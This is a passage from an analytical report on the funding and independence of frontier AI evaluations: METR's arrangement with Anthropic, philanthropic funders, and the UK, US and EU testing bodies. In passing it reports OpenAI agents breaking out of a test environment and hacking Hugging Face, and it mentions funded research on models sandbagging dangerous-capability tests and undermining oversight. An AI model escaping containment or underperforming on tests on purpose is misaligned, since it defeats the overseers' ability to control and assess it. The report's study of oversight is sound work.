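METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much its research had sped up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two side by side. The public version, from August, describes a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly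 two" would have been more informative.

The numerical difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version would have left readers more confident than Anthropic's own staff were. No outside benchmark could have revealed this, because finding it required comparing two versions of a document. Anthropic let METR publish the criticism, which is some evidence that it keeps its promise not to veto findings.

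### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay by SE Gyges (2026), argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The essay appeared on 16 September, after Amodei had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator but before Anthropic announced either the Accenture deal or METR's terms.

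SE Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some AI lab staff. SE Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

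METR's policy is to reduce conflicts and disclose those that remain. Disclosure is useful, but readers can't tell from a general statement about social ties who knows whom, or whether those people worked on the report. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. METR has $71 million in new commitments and could easily afford this. However, these ties did not stop METR from disagreeing publicly in at least one case, over the warning threshold.

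SE Gyges also argues that an organisation that takes free tokens is not financially independent, because tokens are the labs' main product and are worth a great deal. SE Gyges adds that some of METR's philanthropic funding comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic.

The objection about size is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, and SE Gyges believed that very few of them worked directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website now lists 27 technical staff, and the new funding should allow it to hire more, but six people in Anthropic's offices still can't follow everything the company does. They have to choose what to examine, and they may have to rely on employees to tell them where to look. Accenture could supply far more people, but Anthropic pays it. So far, Anthropic has not announced a large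 embedded evaluator that takes no money from it.

The last objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic could remove them if they became too troublesome. SE Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The essay adds that self-regulation is mostly limited to fields such as film and music, where government regulation would raise free speech questions. This overlooks cases such as American stockbrokers, whose industry body writes and enforces their rules. But a government agency supervises that body, which supports the essay's main point.

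SE Gyges also accuses Amodei of a malicious lie, which is unnecessary to the argument. Amodei wrote that evaluators would verify and report, and did not claim that they could punish the company. But the comparison with banks is misleading about how much power METR has, whatever he intended.

SE Gyges might accept how METR once described its own role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had not meant to present its work as an audit or as "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said its priority was developing the science of evaluation. It now has much better access but still cannot stop a release.

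In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to speak of verifying or auditing because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should instead produce evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the evidence and the evaluators. Scrutiny of the evaluators would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones.

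If Cotra is right, METR can be useful without any power over Anthropic, and its social ties matter less because readers can check its reasoning. But her argument depends on readers seeing the evidence. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra wanted to avoid, and SE Gyges's objections are strongest when they have to do so.

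Anthropic defends the arrangement as a compromise. Some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This is a clear improvement over a system card that the company writes alone.

### Dependence on money and dependence on access

Whether Anthropic pays outside researchers is a poor guide to whether they can publish their findings. METR takes no money from Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic will pay the researchers who receive its wellbeing grants, and it has given up any right to block or delay their findings.

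| | Wellbeing grantees | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, while developers supply free tokens |
| What may they see? | Models, through research access to the API | About as much as an employee | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| What may Anthropic redact? | No redaction right reported | Unclear | Sensitive non-public information, as Anthropic judges |
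| Can Anthropic block publication? | No | Unclear | No |

This is partly because the grantees will see few secrets. Anthropic risks little by letting a psychologist publish freely about a chatbot that anyone can use. An evaluator who has read internal plans could reveal much more, and hardly any company would grant such access without some right to redact.

Dependence on access is also harder to escape than dependence on funding. Suppose a university team uses its grant to show that Claude handles eating disorders badly. Anthropic could refuse the team a second grant, but the team could find another funder and keep testing the public version of Claude. Now suppose METR publishes a harsh report and Anthropic asks METR's staff to leave. METR would keep its donors and could still pay its employees, but it couldn't repeat the study, and no other funder could restore its access.

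Publicity gives METR some protection that the university team lacks. Anthropic announced the arrangement, so expelling METR would attract attention and probably damage the company's reputation, whereas few people would hear about a rejected grant application. A gradual loss of access would be harder to notice. Anthropic could answer questions more slowly or leave METR's staff out of a few important meetings, and each decision might have an innocent explanation.

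## Philanthropic funding of AI evaluations

METR can refuse developers' money because donors pay for most of its work. The field's biggest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the $7 billion it has given away. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare.

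Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so comparing its grants with the developers' programs can help show whether commercial interests affect which tests developers fund. Its priorities are similar to theirs, although Moskovitz and Tuna's early investment in Anthropic complicates the comparison.

### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and it did not limit the call to dangerous abilities. For example, it recommended $622,167 for a University of Oxford project to test whether language models can replicate the results of papers in computational science and engineering. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark based on the online work of software engineers, managers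 and accountants.

Tests like these provide more evidence about which jobs agents could soon do than about weapons. They can also help developers improve their products. The professors who led the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon projects build agents themselves, and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon co-founded a company that develops one. Open Philanthropy, which worries about rapid AI progress, may therefore have slightly accelerated it. It had expected grantees to do some agent development, since a benchmark's builders usually need a capable agent to show what current models can do, but it wanted most of the effort to go into measurement.

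According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American AI safety institutes used two other benchmarks from this call to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers biology research skills such as designing laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days. Grant-funded benchmarks can be used before a model's release only if someone with early access chooses to run them.

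The funder acknowledged that neither benchmark was a convincing test of catastrophic danger. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench did not directly test whether a model could find serious unknown vulnerabilities.

### The 2025 call for better capability evaluations

Open Philanthropy issued its second call partly in response to these weaknesses. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, and anyone, including companies, could apply until 1 April 2025.

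The first of Open Philanthropy's three funding areas was harder tests of AI agents. It was most interested in four abilities: doing AI research, adapting to unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts, preferably for days, and on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only provide evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability. For example, a model that fails an easy hacking puzzle probably can't attack a power station, but solving the puzzle doesn't show that a model can.

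The second area was the science of evaluation. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much a finished model's score can be raised by better prompts and software, and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. It also asked how easily someone could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities without outsiders noticing.

The third area was access for outside evaluators. Suggested topics included legal protection for them and ways to test models that companies use only internally. Open Philanthropy was also interested in verifiable auditing, in which a developer would run an outsider's test and use cryptography or secure hardware to prove that it had used the right model and reported the true score. The developer would not have to hand over the model, and in some versions it would not see the questions. This would address the problem of a developer running a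 finished test on its own model, but Coefficient Giving says the method still needs significant breakthroughs.

The AI Safety Fund and Anthropic did not list access among the topics of their 2024 calls. Open Philanthropy mentioned planning bounties for people who beat the scores that companies report. These bounties would expose companies that had not tried hard enough to find their own models' abilities, so a developer has much less reason than a philanthropy to pay for them.

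Some people who worry about AI doubted that the approach would help. Under the launch announcement, a commenter, Søren, argued that evaluations mainly support developers' voluntary safety policies, which the commenter regarded as "safety-washing", and that no useful decision could follow from tests like Cybench. Open Philanthropy replied that developers were not the main audience, that voluntary policies should not govern releases in the long term, and that the tests were useful but imperfect evidence. That is a reasonable account of the funder's aims, but nothing prevents a developer from running a charity-funded test for free and citing a reassuring result.

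### How the terms compare with the developers' calls

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | AI Safety Fund, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Dangerous abilities of agents, the science of evaluation, outside access | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents | Cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy, misalignment, with some science and social effects |
| Size of grant | $200,000 to $5 million | $350,000 to $600,000, or up to $500,000 for work on agents | Unpublished |
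| Duration | No limit in the launch announcement | One year | A pilot of a few weeks, then a larger project or purchase |
| Main conditions | Hard, realistic tasks tied to a catastrophic risk, and a private set of questions | Mostly deployed models, a conflict-of-interest policy and a grant agreement | Anthropic's ten features of a good test |

The largest grant available was more than eight times the AI Safety Fund's maximum. It could support a much larger human trial than the one Hong and colleagues ran. Small teams could also ask for less than the fund's minimum for biosecurity and cybersecurity grants.

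Applicants to Open Philanthropy spent about an hour on an expression of interest, and those who did well could expect to spend two to six hours on a full proposal. Open Philanthropy's own staff then investigated the most promising projects, so the funder kept control of both the topics and the recipients, as Anthropic did. Applicants had to trust its judgement. Grantees still depended on developers for access to private models.

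### Why a charity chose similar risks

All three funders wanted tests of hacking and of what agents can do without supervision. They overlapped less on biology. Open Philanthropy paid for LAB-Bench under its first call, but biology was not among its four main interests in 2025. Applicants could still propose tests of other abilities if they explained how these might lead to a catastrophe.

Developers' money alone therefore can't explain the focus on these dangers. Open Philanthropy had no product to protect, and it published its first call before either Anthropic or the AI Safety Fund did. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation became interested in AI safety about ten years ago because a disaster, though it seemed unlikely, would have enormous consequences. A funder who reasons this way will tend to favour tests for weapons and loss of control rather than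 tests for everyday harms, whatever their commercial interests.

Philanthropy may also have helped create demand for the evaluations that developers fund. Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. METR says it prototyped a way for developers to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many have adopted policies based on the idea. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way, and its 2024 call to fund outside evaluators was largely for tests to go with that policy.

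The funders did not set their priorities independently. Open Philanthropy drew its 2025 list of dangerous abilities partly from an essay by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. It also received feedback on the draft from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which received an AI Safety Fund grant later that year. When people with similar beliefs advise several funders, the funders' calls for proposals may well be similar even without any request from a company. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that these are the most important risks, but it counts against a purely commercial explanation.

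### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz was once a non-voting observer on its board. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, but Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in "our foundation". This suggests Good Ventures, the couple's foundation and the founding partner of Coefficient Giving.

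The stake's size is less certain than its existence. *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026) cites a November 2025 Forbes estimate of $500 million and a later one that put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments into general categories and does not name Anthropic.

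In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass cited this holding to argue that METR, which Amodei had just suggested as an embedded evaluator, is "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) wrote that the stake makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures funds the organisations that support METR. If Anthropic failed, he argued, METR's funders would lose their money, so METR can't risk damaging the company.

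The public record only weakly supports his claim about the portfolio. If the tax filing counted the stake at $500 million and the foundation's other assets have not changed, the stake would be about 44% of the total even at $7.7 billion. If the filing used a higher value, the share could be more than half. Either would be a very large holding in one company, but nobody outside the foundation can confirm that it is a majority.

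The link from Good Ventures to METR is also weaker than Bass suggests. METR currently lists The Audacious Project, several foundations, pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute as supporters, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. SE Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but found $10 million that came through a Coefficient Giving-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. If that sum is part of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August, it is about 14% of them. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Some of the couple's money could also reach METR through the pooled funds on its list.

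Other donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna have also been investors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn and Schmidt both contributed to the AI Safety Fund. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, and METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's wealth. Anthropic does not pay METR, but several donors who fund evaluations of Anthropic have also invested in the company.

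### The replies

METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies. This is relevant to the "payroll" accusation but does not address donors who own shares in those companies. Moskovitz replied that he and Tuna get "no personal benefit" from the shares, which is a good answer to a charge of personal greed. But their foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose, and its grantees could benefit. Berger added that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving, but this makes little difference to a grantee if Good Ventures holds them and pays for the grants.

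Moskovitz's public statements are better evidence in his favour. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, he told The New York Times that the company and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". A donor who mainly wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to say this that day.

METR's work also gives Bass's theory little support. METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's risk report two weeks before the listing, when investors were unlikely to welcome them. But its overall verdict on catastrophic risk suited Anthropic, so its reports don't show whether it would publish a truly damaging conclusion.

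### Marriages, jobs and disclosure

Personal ties are easier to document than the flow of money. An older page on METR's website, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser to METR who was then director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, and discloses his marriage to Anthropic's president. He therefore worked at the field's main funder while advising an evaluator that might examine his spouse's company.

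People also move between these organisations. Ajeya Cotra, for example, commented on the 2025 call as an Open Philanthropy employee and now works at METR. Such moves are common in a young field with few experts, and someone who knows how grants work can be useful to a non-profit. But they also make friendships between funders and evaluators likely, and unsuccessful applicants may wonder whether connections influenced the decision.

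Career prospects could affect an evaluator's judgement more directly than a donor's portfolio could. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, which METR disclosed. Someone who hopes to be hired by Anthropic has an immediate reason not to upset it, whereas a fall in the company's share price would affect METR's budget only indirectly, through at least one foundation.

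Bak-Coleman also examines AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He objects that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Readers can check for such stakes only if both the evaluator's donors and the companies' investors are public. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake became widely known because they are famous and Forbes tracks their wealth, but a less prominent donor's stake could easily go unnoticed.

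### Reliance on a few donors

Even a donor with no shares in any AI developer could have too much influence if evaluators had no other source of funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a few recurring sources fund the evaluations in system cards. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $34.6 million from one of them, Coefficient Giving, between March 2025 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving also made a single grant of $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

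Such grants can pay for work that no developer would commission. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR to investigate. Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of work would clearly not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He has an interest in making this argument, but few other funders could have kept Redwood running at that scale until it was needed.

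Depending on one donor is risky because the donor can change its mind. In 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a few areas that accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. The foundation planned to keep increasing its support for most of the other areas, and AI evaluation was not harmed. But a small share of Good Ventures' budget can be most of a grantee's income, so an evaluator may avoid criticising the donor's views about which risks matter.

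More money is coming, much of it from AI companies' shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put at about $37.8 billion in total when the company was worth $380 billion. The same calculation at a valuation of $965 billion gives about $97 billion, if their stakes have not shrunk. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle a large part of the new giving. Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but that position may become harder to defend if Anthropic's staff become some of its main donors.

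METR would have to decide how far its ban on gifts from AI companies' employees extends. If an Anthropic employee gave $10 million to Coefficient Giving, and its staff independently chose to give the money to METR, the gift might comply with the wording of the ban, but that compliance would do much less to protect METR's reputation for independence.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI companies' shares fell, budgets for checking those companies would shrink just when the checks became more necessary. Financial pressure could tempt a developer to cut corners on safety. Coefficient Giving is partly protected because its founders' fortune came mainly from Facebook and because Good Ventures also owns hundreds of public stocks. Evaluators that come to rely on gifts of Anthropic or OpenAI shares would have less protection, unless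 the donors sold the shares early and set the money aside.

### Foundations with other priorities

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $500 million over five years on five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Only security is obviously connected to the dangers in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

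The coalition could fund tests of how chatbots answer voters' questions or whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. But evaluation is not its main purpose, and its grants could equally go to schools, museums or legal research. This may help explain why tests of social harms are relatively scarce. The foundations that care most about these harms have plenty of money but, unlike Open Philanthropy with catastrophic risks, have not made building benchmarks a priority.

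The two groups of funders overlap somewhat. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also supported METR, the AI Safety Fund and the laboratory trial. Some foundations interested in social harms have also invested in developers. Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, both members of Humanity AI, joined the Nathan Cummings Foundation in buying just under 50,000 Anthropic shares when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its holding.

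## Government funding of AI evaluations

A government testing institute has no model to sell, and its budget doesn't grow when a developer's shares rise. A government can also pass laws that force a company to cooperate, which a charity cannot do. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body that evaluates AI models, but so far only the EU's body has a legal right to examine them.

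### The UK institute's budget and staff

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests frontier models before release, does its own research and funds outside researchers. In October 2025 its parent department, then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without saying over what period. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the institute's annual budget to about £100 million.

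Even £60 million (about $80 million) a year is eight times the AI Safety Fund's entire initial funding, but it is well below what a single developer can afford. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation alone.

The money pays mainly for people and computing. The AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting talented people to government for less than they could earn in industry. A civil servant's salary doesn't depend on pleasing a developer, but someone who came from OpenAI and could earn more by going back has the same reason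 to avoid offending one as the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

Unlike most grantees, the institute can test unreleased models itself and interpret the results. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use, so it influences how others measure AI.

### The institute's own grants

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* announced about 20 small exploratory grants for research on risks from the systems and infrastructure around a model. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice may do little harm to one user but a lot of harm if every hospital relies on it. The institute later selected 20 projects in its first grant scheme.

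The AI Security Institute opened a second scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, in March 2025. The fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on subjects including cyberattacks, misuse, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and failures in finance, healthcare and energy (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). Applicants could also propose other subjects. The maximum grant, roughly $270,000, was smaller than the minimum in the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity and cybersecurity calls.

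Only universities and non-profits could apply, which excluded commercial evaluation firms. The institute offered its grantees a chance for their research to feed into its tests of real models, which was more valuable than a large sum. Philanthropic grants paid for two of the benchmarks that government testers have used on models before release, but those grantees had no such link to the testers in advance.

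Staff called research sponsors help applicants refine their proposals and then meet them regularly during the project. The institute pays monthly for work already done, after the grantee reports progress. These arrangements give a public funder more continuing influence over the work than a foundation that pays in advance and waits for the paper.

### Who selects projects for the Alignment Project

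The institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. Most of this research is not evaluation. For example, one grant went to LawZero, a non-profit designing a system to judge how reliable information is, and another went to economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. But the fund is a useful test of whether a government can take developers' money without giving them a say in how it is spent.

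The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, governments, charities and investors. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth. The coalition also supplies computing, including up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon, according to CIFAR, the research organisation through which Canada contributes.

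The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Awards averaged up to £450,000.

The selection process had several steps:

1. Research sponsors at the institute scored short expressions of interest for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team.
2. Shortlisted applicants spent about a month improving their proposals with a sponsor.
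3. A panel that did not include those sponsors assessed the full proposals.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the third step is meant to prevent sponsors from favouring proposals they had helped to write. The panel is therefore independent of the institute's own staff, but nothing in the rules makes it independent of the contributors. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Neither document names the members of the selection board or bars contributors from sitting on it.

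In practice, OpenAI's money was somewhat more separate from the selection of projects. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of projects the fund can support, from a pool that experts had already reviewed. The timetable supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its contribution alongside the winners in 2026. Joining late is quite a good safeguard, but it happened by accident here. Anthropic and Amazon belonged to the coalition from the start, and the rules allowed them to score applications, though it is not public whether they did.

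The research topics were probably less exposed to company influence than the choice of recipients was. The institute wrote the research agenda and chose areas it thought the field had neglected. The expert advisers who guide the fund's direction include Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the grant recipients. Advising on direction is different from choosing recipients, and the institute says it took conflicts of interest into account, but it has not explained how it did so for LawZero's grant.

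Grantees own what they produce, though the project receives a worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The institute told applicants that any restrictions on publication would be decided case by case and would depend on which funder paid. The limits might be stricter for companies, which could receive investment in exchange for equity. A university team would need to know which funder was paying before it could tell how freely it could publish. Anthropic's wellbeing grants, which come from a single developer, have a clearer rule on publication.

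The institute promised another round for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It expects to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute did not become a research funder, because grants take up the time of its technical staff, who are its scarcest resource.

### How Britain lost early access for 17 days

The institute relies on developers to share models voluntarily for testing before release, because no British law requires them to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's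 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) includes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already declined to submit a model the previous month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

The administration withdrew the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. Testers often have only a few weeks between a finished model and its release, so a gap that long could use up the time for a whole evaluation.

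Neither the institute's budget nor its relations with the companies could have prevented this, because a publicly funded tester that relies on foreign developers also relies on those developers' government.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, considered the problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises the institute's work but notes that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it early access or news of incidents, and no one is required to act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independently verify companies' safety claims and stop a release.

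The government has resisted mandatory testing of frontier AI. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to technology made abroad if it legislated alone. This is a serious objection for a market of Britain's size, because a company could release its models everywhere else first. A law might not have helped in September either, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to defy one government to obey the other. But Britain lost access that month without having passed any law, which also weakens the case for the present system.

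### The US centre's agreements

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name, it received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, a small fraction of the British budget.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and allowed the government to suggest safety improvements but not impose them.

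CAISI can also consult agencies that hold classified knowledge about weapons. A university team can check a model's answer about a pathogen against published literature, but not against classified weapons research.

The American government also has more informal influence over developers than CAISI's agreements suggest. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration in July 2026 as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers whose business depends on the government's goodwill are unlikely to turn its testers away. But outsiders can't see the limits of this power, and a president can use it for purposes other than safety.

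### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models itself. It can do so when a company's own information is not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or to investigate a risk to the whole of the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

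Neither the British nor the American body has a comparable power. But the power is a backstop that the office would not normally use on every new model, so developers and those they invite still do most of the testing before release.

The office also needs outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six parts. Four covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Another covered wider risks to society, and the last was for software to test agents. As with any contract, the buyer specifies the work, but here the buyer is the Commission rather than the company being tested.

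The AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, and requires them to be independent of any AI provider. METR, which has a contract to help the AI Office, could meet a strict reading of that rule on cash funding. Free tokens from developers and staff working in Anthropic's offices would be harder to reconcile with it. A regulator that excluded everyone with such ties might have very few experts left to appoint.

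### Answers to the five questions

| Question | UK institute's own tests | Alignment Project | US centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | British taxpayers | Governments, charities, investors and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | American taxpayers | The EU budget |
| Who chooses the topics? | The institute, within a remit set by ministers | The institute, with outside advisers | The centre, under the Commerce Department and the White House | The Commission, within the AI Act |
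| Who chooses the recipients? | Its own staff do the testing | A panel and a selection board, but contributors may also score applications | Its own staff do most of the testing | The Commission, by public tender |
| Who controls access to the models? | Developers, and for 17 days in 2026 the White House | Mostly developers, though the fund can offer credits | Developers, by agreement | The Commission can demand it |
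| Who may publish? | The institute, on terms with developers that are largely unpublished | Grantees, with any limits set case by case | The centre, on terms that are largely unpublished | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

The last row is the weakest for the British and American bodies. Both have published critical findings about models, but a reader can't tell what they agreed to leave out. Some results would help an attacker, and a government that learns of a serious weakness may want to keep it secret for its own reasons.

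### Changes of name and agenda

Both bodies changed their names in 2025, soon after changes of government. In Britain, where Labour had taken office the previous July, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with a new team and excluded subjects.

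The evidence suggests a moderate change. The 20 projects on systemic risks went ahead after the renaming, and the Challenge Fund covered hospitals and energy grids as well as hackers. The Alignment Project, which opened five months after the renaming, deals with a classic safety question largely unrelated to crime. Bias clearly became a lower priority, however. A researcher testing whether a hiring model treats women unfairly would have had a weaker case for a grant from the institute after February 2025 than before. Some social questions have moved elsewhere in government. The Treasury's 2026 package includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, equal to a sixth of the institute's original annual budget.

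The American change was sharper. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre in June 2025 and said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He wanted it to help American companies innovate, to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation. *Wired* had already reported that NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with its outside research partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

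In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the centre to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre found these models less capable than leading American models, much easier to hijack when working as agents, and more likely to repeat the party's claims. Lutnick presented the result as proof that American AI dominates.

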